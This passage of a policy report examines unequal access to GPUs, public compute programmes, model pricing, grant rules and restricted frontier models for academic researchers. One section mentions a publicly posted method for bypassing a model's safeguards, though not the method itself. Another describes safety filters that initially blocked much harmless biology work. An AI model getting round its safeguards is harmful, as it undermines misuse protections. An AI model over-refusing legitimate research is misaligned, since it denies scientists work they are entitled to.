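These figures probably understate the computing power the research took. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the published number of GPUs with the number the author reported. In 46% of these cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, and in 15%, fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper. A group that bases its budget on published papers will therefore tend to run out of computing power.

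The median also can't show which projects people gave up on. A group with four GPUs picks questions it can answer with four GPUs, so one would expect a low median whether or not the shortage matters.

Outside computer science, supercomputers are still used mostly for work other than AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* searched the acknowledgements of scientific papers for mentions of supercomputers. In 2024, about 16% of the papers that mentioned one also used AI methods, but only about 1% of AI papers acknowledged a supercomputer. The search misses roughly a third of the papers that acknowledge one, but counting them would still leave the share of AI papers small. Much AI research therefore seems to run on modest equipment.

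Combining AI with simulation is more expensive, but it can extend what a simulation covers. According to Microsoft, as quoted in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, the company could have looked at perhaps 1,000 candidates with a supercomputer alone, but it got through 32.5 million in 80 hours by first using an AI model to screen out the weak ones. A small group might manage the screening, but it would still need somewhere to simulate the remaining candidates.

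### Who has how much

Companies own the largest AI computers. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities. The compute used to train such models has doubled about every five months. At that rate it grows about 28-fold in two years, faster than any university budget.

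Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At the time, Nvidia's H100 chips had barely appeared in academic papers, and the American programme for sharing AI compute had only just started. The survey is therefore a useful baseline for judging whether access has improved, but it does not show what computing power academics have in late 2026.

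Access to computing power also varies among universities. The US government has long given researchers free time on national computing systems. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the standard American classification, accounted for about 71% of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

These two shares are close together, which suggests that the imbalance comes mainly from the small number of users at smaller institutions. If 71% of the users got 75% of the time, the average user at an R1 university got only about a fifth more than the average user elsewhere. Some imbalance is to be expected, because R1 universities employ many of the scientists who need a supercomputer. To judge how unfair the split is, one would need to know what share of those scientists work elsewhere.

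Money for a group's own hardware is also uneven. In the latest annual survey of American computing departments that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from 28.5 million to 45.5 million dollars in one year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Budgets also vary by state, even among R1 universities. Allen and Taufer found that the median computing research budget at these universities was 6.1 million dollars in states that qualify for a federal programme for less competitive research systems, and 14.9 million dollars in all other states.

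*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) counts the GPUs that nine large Australian research organisations run for their own staff. Four of the nine had about 74% of them. The counts range from 38 at the University of Western Australia to 490 at Monash University, and the Gini coefficient across all nine is about 0.36. Including universities with no cluster would raise it, and so would accounting for the age of the chips. The University of Sydney's 108 GPUs were V100s in a cluster with an average age of eight years, while the national science agency, CSIRO, had 444 H100s, which are several generations newer. However, the nine organisations differ in size, so their holdings per researcher may be more equal.

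The differences between countries are much larger. According to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15%. The paper also adds up the capacity of each country's machines on the Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, from 1995 to 2024. More countries have joined the list over time, but most of the power has stayed with a few. Countries with more capacity also published more breakthrough papers that combined AI with supercomputing. (A breakthrough here is a paper among the 1% most cited in its field and year that also introduced a term that later papers took up.)

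That correlation is weak evidence that supercomputers cause breakthroughs, because large, rich countries have more scientists as well as more supercomputers. The comparison also leaves out any country without a machine on the list or without a breakthrough, so it can't show how countries without a supercomputer perform.

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that only 5% of Africa's AI research community has the computing power for complex AI tasks, and that the rest rely on limited free tools. It also reports that one cycle of trying something and adjusting it takes African researchers six days, compared with 30 minutes in the G7 countries. At those rates, 20 cycles would take four months in Africa and ten hours in the G7. Channing and Ghosh took these figures from an earlier publication and do not explain who counted as part of the community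 or which tasks counted as complex. The 5% figure indicates a very large gap, but it is too rough to serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

### Do more GPUs bring more citations?

If more computing power makes research more influential, laboratories with fewer GPUs will later receive less recognition and funding. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether computing power has this effect in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, using 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing.

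They first used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, and checked it against 400 papers that people had annotated by hand. They then looked up the peak speed of each type of chip and gave each paper a score:

$$\text{capacity} = \max_g \,(n_g \times p_g)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of GPUs of type $g$ that the paper reports, and $p_g$ is the peak speed of one such GPU. If a paper reports several setups, only the most powerful counts. The comparisons that depend on the size of this score mainly use the 5,360 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs.

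The median score rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals four Nvidia A100s at 312 trillion each, which agrees with the median that Hao and colleagues found. Better chips caused much of the increase. Only about 12% of the 2025 papers that reported their number of GPUs used nine or more. Even so, a group still using its 2020 hardware would have fallen far behind the median.

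GPU capacity was much more concentrated than citations or awards. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84% to 90% of reported capacity, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of paper awards. About 14.5% of these papers were among the 10% most cited, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for conference. Ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher, and a hundred times as much with a ranking about seven points higher. Capacity explained almost none of the remaining variation between papers. Adjusting citations for field in a different way gave a smaller, imprecise estimate of the effect.

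This is good evidence that a poor group can write a well-cited paper in this field, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter.

Chen and colleagues rank papers only against others on the same topic, so their result leaves out any influence a group loses through its choice of topic. Papers on AI agents and code models reported high capacity, while papers on syntax and sentiment analysis reported low capacity. A group with two old GPUs may work on syntax because it lacks the computing power to work on agents.

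The data also include only papers that a leading conference accepted. Hao and colleagues found that groups with more GPUs had higher acceptance rates, although reputation and contacts may explain some of the difference. If a shortage of compute mainly prevents publication, a study of published papers will miss most of its effect.

The score measures the hardware a paper reports but not how long anyone used it. A group that borrowed eight GPUs for a day gets the same score as one that ran eight for a year. This probably makes the link with citations look weaker than it is. Citations also miss some influence, such as that of a model that thousands of people download and use without writing a paper.

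Compute seems to matter more for the most highly cited papers. In Chen and colleagues' data, high-capacity papers were 1.5 times as likely as others to be among the 20% most cited, but 2.1 times as likely to be in the top 5%. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* found a larger effect with a stricter cutoff. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of papers that used both AI and a supercomputer were among the 1% most cited. Across all fields, such papers had a predicted 16% chance of introducing a new term that others took up, compared with about 5% for papers that used neither. That estimate adjusts for the authors' earlier citations and their university's rank, but groups that get supercomputer time may still be better in unmeasured ways.

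Extra GPUs do little for an ordinary paper but may do much more for the rare paper that changes a field. How much this matters for inequality depends on what funders reward. A small group can keep up if funders mostly reward steady publication, but probably not if they mostly reward a few famous results.

### How public programmes share computing time

Public programmes usually award computing time much as research funders award money. They open a call, researchers describe a project and estimate how much time it needs, and reviewers or staff decide who gets it.

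#### The United States

The US has two main programmes, and both are changing. ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation, shares time on general scientific computers. It has several tiers, so a researcher can quickly get a small allocation for a first project, while large requests go through competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. The figures on R1 universities mostly come from the years of its predecessor, XSEDE, so they can't show whether the quick tier has changed who gets in. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

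The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is specifically for AI. It started as a pilot in 2024 and, by NSF's count, has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded 35 million dollars over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work with a partner in Texas. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, they will run a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that provide computers, and offer training and user support.

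The 35 million dollars, or 7 million a year, pays for organisation and support. Most of the compute has to come from elsewhere. During the pilot, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits committed resources, including datasets and chips. NVIDIA promised support worth 30 million dollars, including 24 million in computing, and Microsoft promised 20 million in cloud credits. Another partner offered a million GPU hours. Shared equally among 900 teams, those hours would come to about 1,100 each, enough for all the testing in the brain-scan project but only about an eighth of the pre-training.

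Companies can give more than a science budget can, but they choose what to give. Some of the pilot's offers were for particular subjects, such as AI safety or climate change. A permanent service that depends on donations will need the donors to keep renewing them.

NSF is also setting up state and regional hubs, which will offer compute to researchers, students and teachers through partnerships that involve state and local governments. These may suit smaller colleges better than a national competition, because hub staff can get to know nearby institutions.

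#### The United Kingdom

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The UK government said in a parliamentary answer in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AIRR was free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) lists open access routes for academic and industrial projects, but in July 2026 the government's page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), stated that the open access call had closed.

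The programme is unusual because it was independently evaluated from an early stage. According to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the government paid the consultants London Economics about 265,000 pounds to assess the 250-million-pound project, including whether it had improved access to compute. Salmon (2026) describes the first results in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities. The vast majority of users surveyed said that the benefits outweighed the time and resources that access required, and around two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services.

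The UK has well over a hundred universities, so the 43 are a minority. They averaged nearly ten projects each, but a few may have had dozens and many only one. The survey may also understate unequal access because it covered people who had used the machines. It left out anyone who gave up halfway through the application because it wasn't worth the effort, and anyone who never heard of the call.

During the evaluation, AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand. If machines have room and most universities have no project on them, adding machines won't bring those universities in. But the spare capacity may not last. London Economics already saw signs of a shortage, because a government venture fund had begun giving start-ups time on the same machines. If capacity becomes scarce, reviewers will have to be more selective, which will probably favour applicants with a track record.

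The UK government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis expects demand for AI compute to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, so even this expansion might not make compute less scarce. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute. These programmes account for just under a third of academics' use, though the survey behind that figure probably over-represented existing users of national machines. Most academic computing therefore happens elsewhere, often on clusters that a university or a single group pays for, and national programmes can offset only some of the differences between those clusters.

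#### The European Union

The EU has committed roughly 7 billion euros, or about a billion a year, to EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, for 2021 to 2027. This is far more than the UK has spent on AIRR, though the money covers many kinds of supercomputing. In October 2025, the European Commission added a strategy for AI in science, promising shared infrastructure and centres that support academic researchers and under-resourced institutions.

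*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* finds that the EU as a whole remains competitive in research that combines AI and supercomputing, even though the US and China have far more capacity. This fits the idea that shared machines help, but a total for 27 countries can't show whether a small university group in a poorer member state got any time on them. The paper also warns that infrastructure alone won't be enough, and that countries need to invest in skills and in partnerships between leading and emerging institutions.

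### Groups without technical staff

Suppose a historian wants to use a language model to read 50,000 scanned letters. She finds a call for free GPU time and has to state on the form how many GPU hours she needs, though she has never used a GPU. If her application succeeds, she gets an account on a machine that she can control only by typing commands. To run anything, she has to write a script specifying how many GPUs she wants and for how long, submit it, and wait in a queue. If the script has a mistake, she finds out when her turn comes, and then she has to queue again.

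In a large computer science department, a colleague could help her through this in an afternoon. Channing and Ghosh report that waits typically run from days to weeks, and that complex applications favour institutions that already have technical infrastructure. They also describe a problem that surprises even machine-learning researchers. Supercomputers are usually good at reading a few huge files, but AI datasets often consist of millions of small ones, such as images, which can slow the file system so much that administrators discourage them.

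The historian is a realistic case. Technopolis found that references to AI in research papers grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster built for such researchers in Austria. It explains that they want a model they can reach at a web address, a notebook with a GPU already attached, and a quota they can understand. Centres that rely on proposals and queues only partly meet these needs. In the Austrian system, users log in through a national identity service, request GPUs through a simple queue, and can use language models through a shared gateway. This solves several of the historian's problems, but the cluster still needs staff to run it, which its builders say others should plan for.

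Unfamiliarity can also keep people from using machines that are free and nearby. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes a cluster that the University of Memphis opened in 2024 for its region. Students at leading research universities use such machines in courses and projects, but few people at the smaller institutions around Memphis had ever used one, so the cluster's team had to teach basic computing skills while trying to attract research.

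Shared GPUs can sit idle while other groups go without. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a US network that pools more than 1,400 GPUs. On average, about 21% of its GPU capacity was in use before it introduced reservations for its A100s, and about 31% afterwards. Some idle time is normal, especially for older cards. But the rise came from a change in the rules and required no new chips, which suggests that how a programme shares its machines can matter as much as how many it has.

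Applications also take time, and poorer institutions have less to spare. Allen and Taufer point out that large universities have staff who help write proposals and can free researchers from teaching, while professors at smaller ones write proposals without that help and on top of their teaching. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science under its Genesis Mission, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university with an established team and a grants office can meet a deadline like that, but a professor who teaches four courses and has no partners yet probably can't. Successful applicants also gain equipment and contacts that help them win the next call.

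Small, quick allocations like those in ACCESS make it easier to apply for computing time, and local help makes it easier to use. *Strategies for Democratization of Supercomputing* (2021) describes the Campus Champions, more than 700 people at over 300 American institutions who helped colleagues use national computers and shared advice with each other. The OECD lists expert support among AIRR's services too. Both ideas are sensible, but the number of champions or support staff does not show whether they brought in groups that would otherwise have stayed away.

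AI agents may take over part of this job. An agent can write the historian's script, explain an error message and estimate how many GPU hours 50,000 letters will take. This would help most where there is no technical colleague to ask. The historian would still need to find out that the call exists and get time from her university to apply.

A better test of open calls would compare who applies with who could have applied, then track whether first-time users come back. The American figures suggest that the results would look worse for applications than for return use. Once researchers outside the top universities had an allocation, they got nearly as much time as everyone else. These groups often lack someone who knows how to request a GPU and what to do with it, and a programme that only buys more GPUs does not solve that problem.

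## Paying for and being allowed to use the strongest AI models

A laboratory without enough GPUs can pay to use a model that runs on another organization's. Most frontier models are available only this way, because companies don't release the trained parameters. The laboratory needs the money, and its university and funder have to allow it to spend money on this. The company and its government also have to accept the laboratory as a customer. Finally, the company has to offer the model to customers at all, which matters more now that AI companies do some of their most striking research with models that nobody else can use.

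### What a frontier model costs

Companies sell access by subscription or by the token. The basic ChatGPT subscription costs 20 dollars a month, and ChatGPT Pro, which has much higher limits, costs 200. Subscriptions suit people who type their questions. For software that calls a model thousands of times, companies usually charge by the token, with a higher price for the text the model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model.

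The cost of running an agent also depends heavily on the price of rereading text. At every step, an agent rereads everything that has happened so far in the run, so it rereads far more than it writes. Companies can cache (store) this text and charge much less for rereading it. For Fable 5.2, the cached price is $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price.

As an illustration, take an agent that works for 100 steps. At each step it reads 3,000 new tokens, such as a file or a program's output, and writes 1,000. Its history grows by 4,000 tokens a step, so over the whole run it rereads 4,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99), or 19.8 million tokens. It also reads 0.3 million new tokens and writes 0.1 million. In dollars:

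$$19.8 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 40 = 10.36$$

Without caching, the laboratory would pay the full input price for the reread text, and the run would cost 164.80 dollars, 16 times as much. Both figures leave out a small surcharge for storing the text. Most commercial agent software caches automatically, but a student's quickly written script may not, and a group without a good programmer may not notice until the bill arrives.

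Published costs for research agents are similar to the lower figure. A full run of the 16-phase social science pipeline mentioned earlier costs 5 to 15 dollars, and a paper from The AI Scientist costs about 15 dollars. FARS is more expensive because it uses 114 million tokens a paper. At Fable 5.2's prices, a paper would cost about 104 dollars if 95% of those tokens were cached text, 4% new input and 1% output, and about 950 dollars with no caching.

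Hard problems can cost much more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased version of its Astra model to solve ten mathematical problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports the cost as under 2,000 dollars each. But OpenAI's statement, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the cost of finding the solutions to "these problems" at roughly 2,000 dollars, which could be the total for all ten, or about 200 dollars each. Either way, the figure covers only the successes, and Willison points out that OpenAI did not mention how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. He also notes that Anthropic spent 100,000 dollars on tokens in a search for weaknesses in cryptography.

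The table shows what 1,000 runs a year would cost a group with a research budget of 50,000 dollars and one with 1,000,000 dollars. A thousand runs a year is about four per working day, which a group of five could easily do.

| Kind of run | Price per run | 1,000 runs | Share of $50,000 | Share of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science pipeline, cheapest | $5 | $5,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 steps on Fable 5.2, with caching | $10.36 | $10,360 | 21% | 1% |
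| One paper from The AI Scientist | $15 | $15,000 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 100 steps on Fable 5.2, without caching | $164.80 | $164,800 | 330% | 16% |
| Hard mathematics problem, low estimate | $200 | $200,000 | 400% | 20% |
| Hard mathematics problem, high estimate | $2,000 | $2,000,000 | 4,000% | 200% |

The smaller group can afford the first three rows only by giving something up. Thirty percent of 50,000 dollars is 15,000 dollars, which might be what it pays its only part-time assistant. The larger group would hardly notice the same bill. At 200 dollars each, 1,000 runs would cost 200,000 dollars, far more than the smaller group could pay. The larger group could pay it by giving up a couple of postdocs.

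Not all large jobs are expensive. Fable 5.2 would process the historian's 50,000 scanned letters for 1,600 dollars if it read 1,500 tokens and wrote 500 for each letter. Anthropic's price list from September 2026 halves the price of the earlier Mythos 5.1 for bulk work that customers don't need immediately. If the same discount applied to Fable 5.2, she would pay 800 dollars. Agents benefit less from bulk discounts, because each step has to wait for the one before.

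Prices are also falling. Fable 5.1 cost 10 dollars for input and 50 for output, and its successor is 20% cheaper. Anthropic reports that the successor scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, up from 52.6% for Fable 5.1. If a task takes the same number of tokens on both models, the cost of each success fell by about 44% in one release. Falling prices help groups that can wait, but they help less in a race, where a group with more money can pay today's price.

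Most scientists don't seem to need many tokens. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. OpenAI, which employs or pays all three researchers, also found that most participants in the free programme would have stayed within the limits of the 20-dollar plan. For work like that, price is a small barrier, at least in rich countries. The finding is weaker evidence about future needs, because academics who have just received a chat assistant may not have learned to run a hundred agents overnight.

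### Whether a grant can pay for it

A group may have enough money for a model but not be allowed to spend it on one. Research grants come with rules about what the money can be used for, and funders wrote most of these rules before language models were in common use.

The US federal cost rules for grants, known as the Uniform Guidance, let a university charge a grant for costs that are necessary, reasonable and part of the funded project. The 2024 edition of the National Science Foundation's *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* lets applicants request money for computer services if they justify the amount. Tokens for a planned analysis, such as labelling 200,000 satellite images, fit that description well.

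A general subscription is harder to justify. The NSF guide typically excludes general-purpose office and computing equipment from direct support, and the Uniform Guidance normally treats office supplies and local telephone costs as overhead, the percentage that a university adds to a grant's direct costs to pay for expenses such as buildings and administration. If a professor uses a ChatGPT account for both the funded project and a lecture, an auditor could reasonably treat it as overhead, like a telephone, rather than as research equipment. A rich university can avoid the question by buying a licence for the whole campus, such as ChatGPT Edu, which R&D World describes as a product OpenAI sells to institutions. At a university without a campus licence, the professor may end up paying personally.

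Overhead also adds to the cost of tokens. Under the Uniform Guidance, universities generally charge overhead on services but not on equipment, which since October 2024 has meant items that cost at least 10,000 dollars. At a university with a 50% overhead rate, the 10,360 dollars for 1,000 cached runs would take 15,540 dollars from a grant, or 31% of a 50,000-dollar budget. A GPU server at the same price would take 10,360. Some universities waive overhead on cloud computing, but elsewhere researchers have an incentive to buy machines, even if a few months of tokens would serve them better.

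Data rules can limit access as much as price does. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to its Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A hospital group whose agreement with patients or a data provider forbids outside storage can't accept that. Eligible customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, and the company is preparing a system that would store the text on an enterprise customer's own servers. A small group without an enterprise contract, or a lawyer to negotiate one, probably has to use an older model or leave the data out. Groups that need the model to run only on machines in the US pay 10% more.

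Grant applicants also have to guess, a year or more before the work starts, how many tokens an agent will use and what they will cost. Large departments have research administrators who have made such estimates before. The safest choice for applicants elsewhere is to request no money for AI or only a subscription, which has a predictable price but may not cover agents at scale.

### Governments that switch models off

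On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer restrictions, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees.

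Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that the company runs them as a cloud service shared by many customers and had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule there. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Two days before the order, a well-known figure had published such a method on X. By several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

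The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and fix them, and to work on standards that later models should meet.

The direct damage to research was probably small. Laboratories lost a model that had existed for three days, and they could keep using Anthropic's older models and competitors' models. The shutdown also didn't favour rich laboratories over poor ones, because a group at Stanford lost access at the same time as a group in Nairobi.

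If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American group made up of citizens would have kept the models, an American group with half its members from abroad would have lost them for that half, and most groups in other countries would have lost them altogether. Companies may get better at checking, since they already verify some users' identities and employers. The next order of this kind could therefore divide laboratories much more sharply, by nationality rather than by what they can pay. Even a general shutdown harms some groups more than others. A large laboratory can hold accounts with several companies and pay an engineer to move its software from one model to another, while a doctoral student halfway through labelling a dataset with one model may have to start again.

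Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) describes a July report by the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee. The committee warned that UK scientists could be cut off from important technologies in AI, space and quantum computing because the country has too little capacity of its own. It asked ministers to explain how the UK would become less dependent on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems. The free UK supercomputers don't remove this dependence, because they can run open-weight models but not Fable 5.

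### Vetting for biology and security research

Companies restrict access too. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 capable enough in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that somebody could misuse it to build weapons or mount large cyberattacks. Its safeguards flag many queries about these subjects and send them to a less capable model. For most applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

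On average, the safeguards make little difference to scientists. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, its less restricted counterpart, scored 75.3%. But the effect can vary by field. An astronomer may never trigger the filter, while a virologist could trigger it every day and get answers from an older model at the moments that matter most. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards after release to reduce false positives substantially, so the original version was evidently blocking a good deal of harmless work.

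Legitimate researchers can apply for exemptions. Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity, through which security teams can get access to Mythos 5.2, and another for the life sciences. This is a sensible way to let specialists work while keeping the most dangerous abilities from everybody else. However, a company will probably find it easier to check a large medical school with a biosafety committee and an official website than a two-person group at a little-known institute or an independent researcher. If reviewers approve applicants partly by reputation, vetting gives well-known laboratories another advantage, much like the selection panels that Merton described.

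This vetting is not necessarily unfair, since some knowledge about pathogens is dangerous in anybody's hands and open access would be a poor remedy. Companies could reduce the burden by publishing how many applications they reject, how long decisions take, and which kinds of institutions and countries the successful applicants come from. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting mostly excludes dangerous users or little-known ones.

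### Models that only their makers can use

A company's staff can use a model before its release. This early access used to matter little to science because the models couldn't do much original research. Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case where it now matters.

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the model, sorted into 372 groups of related results.

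OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Many of the rest came with proofs that a computer can check.

OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the later results took on average about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many mathematicians could afford that much computing, but no amount of grant money would have let them do the same work, because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

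#### What mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians had started to object before the October release. In June, the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, raised concerns about how to attribute results from proprietary models, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, later signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They feared that AI companies racing for solutions would undermine the reasons for doing mathematics.

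OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

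AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Because the companies were unlikely to stop, it also recommends ways to release results responsibly, such as disclosing the prompts, time and computing cost behind each one. Constantin quotes its warning that testing on unavailable models "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

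Apart from inequality, AGMAI is also concerned that a company publishing 722 papers at once leaves most of an author's duties to other people. By the norms of mathematics, authors understand and check their own proofs, take responsibility for them, give talks and answer questions.

OpenAI took up some of the advice on publication but kept testing its internal models on mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it has to evaluate these models on mathematics and other sciences to "accelerate developing the tools to advance those fields". OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promises better citations and exposition in future releases. According to Constantin, it will also pay for workshops and conferences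 on mathematics produced by AI, and says it is working to release the model responsibly.

#### How much the head start matters

OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A company has to use open problems to find out whether a model does original mathematics, since the solutions to solved ones may be in its training data. But a few dozen problems would probably have been enough for a test, and OpenAI tried about 4,000, which made the evaluation a research programme as well. In July, the company had said that its strategy was to put tools in the hands of researchers and that it wasn't trying to solve all the scientific problems itself.

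Poorer mathematicians also benefit. Anyone with an internet connection can read the 722 papers, so a professor at a small college gets them on the same day as one at Princeton. Some mathematicians told TechSpot's reporter, or wrote in public, that they doubted whether they could build on the results without the model. This worry seems exaggerated for correct and complete proofs, because a proof doesn't depend on who found it. The worry is more justified for the problems that aren't in the release. Most of the 4,000 problems did not lead to a published result, and only OpenAI's staff know which approaches the model tried on them and where it got stuck.

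A head start of a few months also matters more in mathematics than in most sciences, because only one person or program can be the first to prove a theorem. A doctoral student who had spent three years on one of the 372 topics may have lost the main result of a thesis in October, and access to the model the following spring would not bring it back. In biology, by contrast, the company would still need partners to test the model's suggestions in the lab.

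### Free access for academics

Companies have responded to worries about access by offering some of it for free. The largest programme for which good figures exist is OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, launched on 29 July 2026. OpenAI explains in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that frontier AI should help more than "a few companies and well-resourced labs". The company promised free access to 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. Each successful applicant could invite up to four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compares the package to the 200-dollar Pro plan and reports that access lasts a year.

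By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications. With four collaborators each, these covered up to 65,000 people for 10,000 places. OpenAI closed the first round, put new applicants on a waiting list and chose among the eligible applications by lottery.

In November, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI doubled the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, from 23 November. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. They get ChatGPT Plus, the 20-dollar plan, instead of the Pro plan offered in the pilot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* reports that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by then and that OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers.

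| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |
| Plan | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus for new grants |
| List price per person and year | $2,400 | $240 |
| Collaborators per grant | up to 4 | up to 2 |
| Selection | lottery | first come, first served |

The July plan would have been worth $240 million a year at list prices once it reached 100,000 people. The November plan is worth about $91 million a year at list prices if the first 20,000 people keep Pro and another 180,000 get Plus. OpenAI therefore doubled the number of people and cut the total value by more than half. That may well be the better policy. If most participants would never have reached the limits of Plus, giving them Pro wasted capacity that could have gone to other researchers. But the change takes the most from the small group that wanted to run long jobs and couldn't pay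 for them, for whom free access might have closed a gap.

#### Who gets in

The July rules admitted only researchers at recognised, degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity. This excludes most teaching colleges and probably many universities in poorer countries. The first institutions with access included the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure in Paris, which already had many advantages. Such a programme can narrow the gap between universities and AI companies while increasing inequality among universities.

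How OpenAI chooses among applicants also matters. A lottery gives everyone who applies in time the same chance, including a professor who heard about the programme late. First come, first served favours people who follow AI news, have a research office that forwards announcements, or happen to be awake when applications open. Researchers disliked the lottery, perhaps because they couldn't plan around it, but it was probably fairer to poorer groups. The difference will be large if the 50,000 grants run out quickly, and small otherwise.

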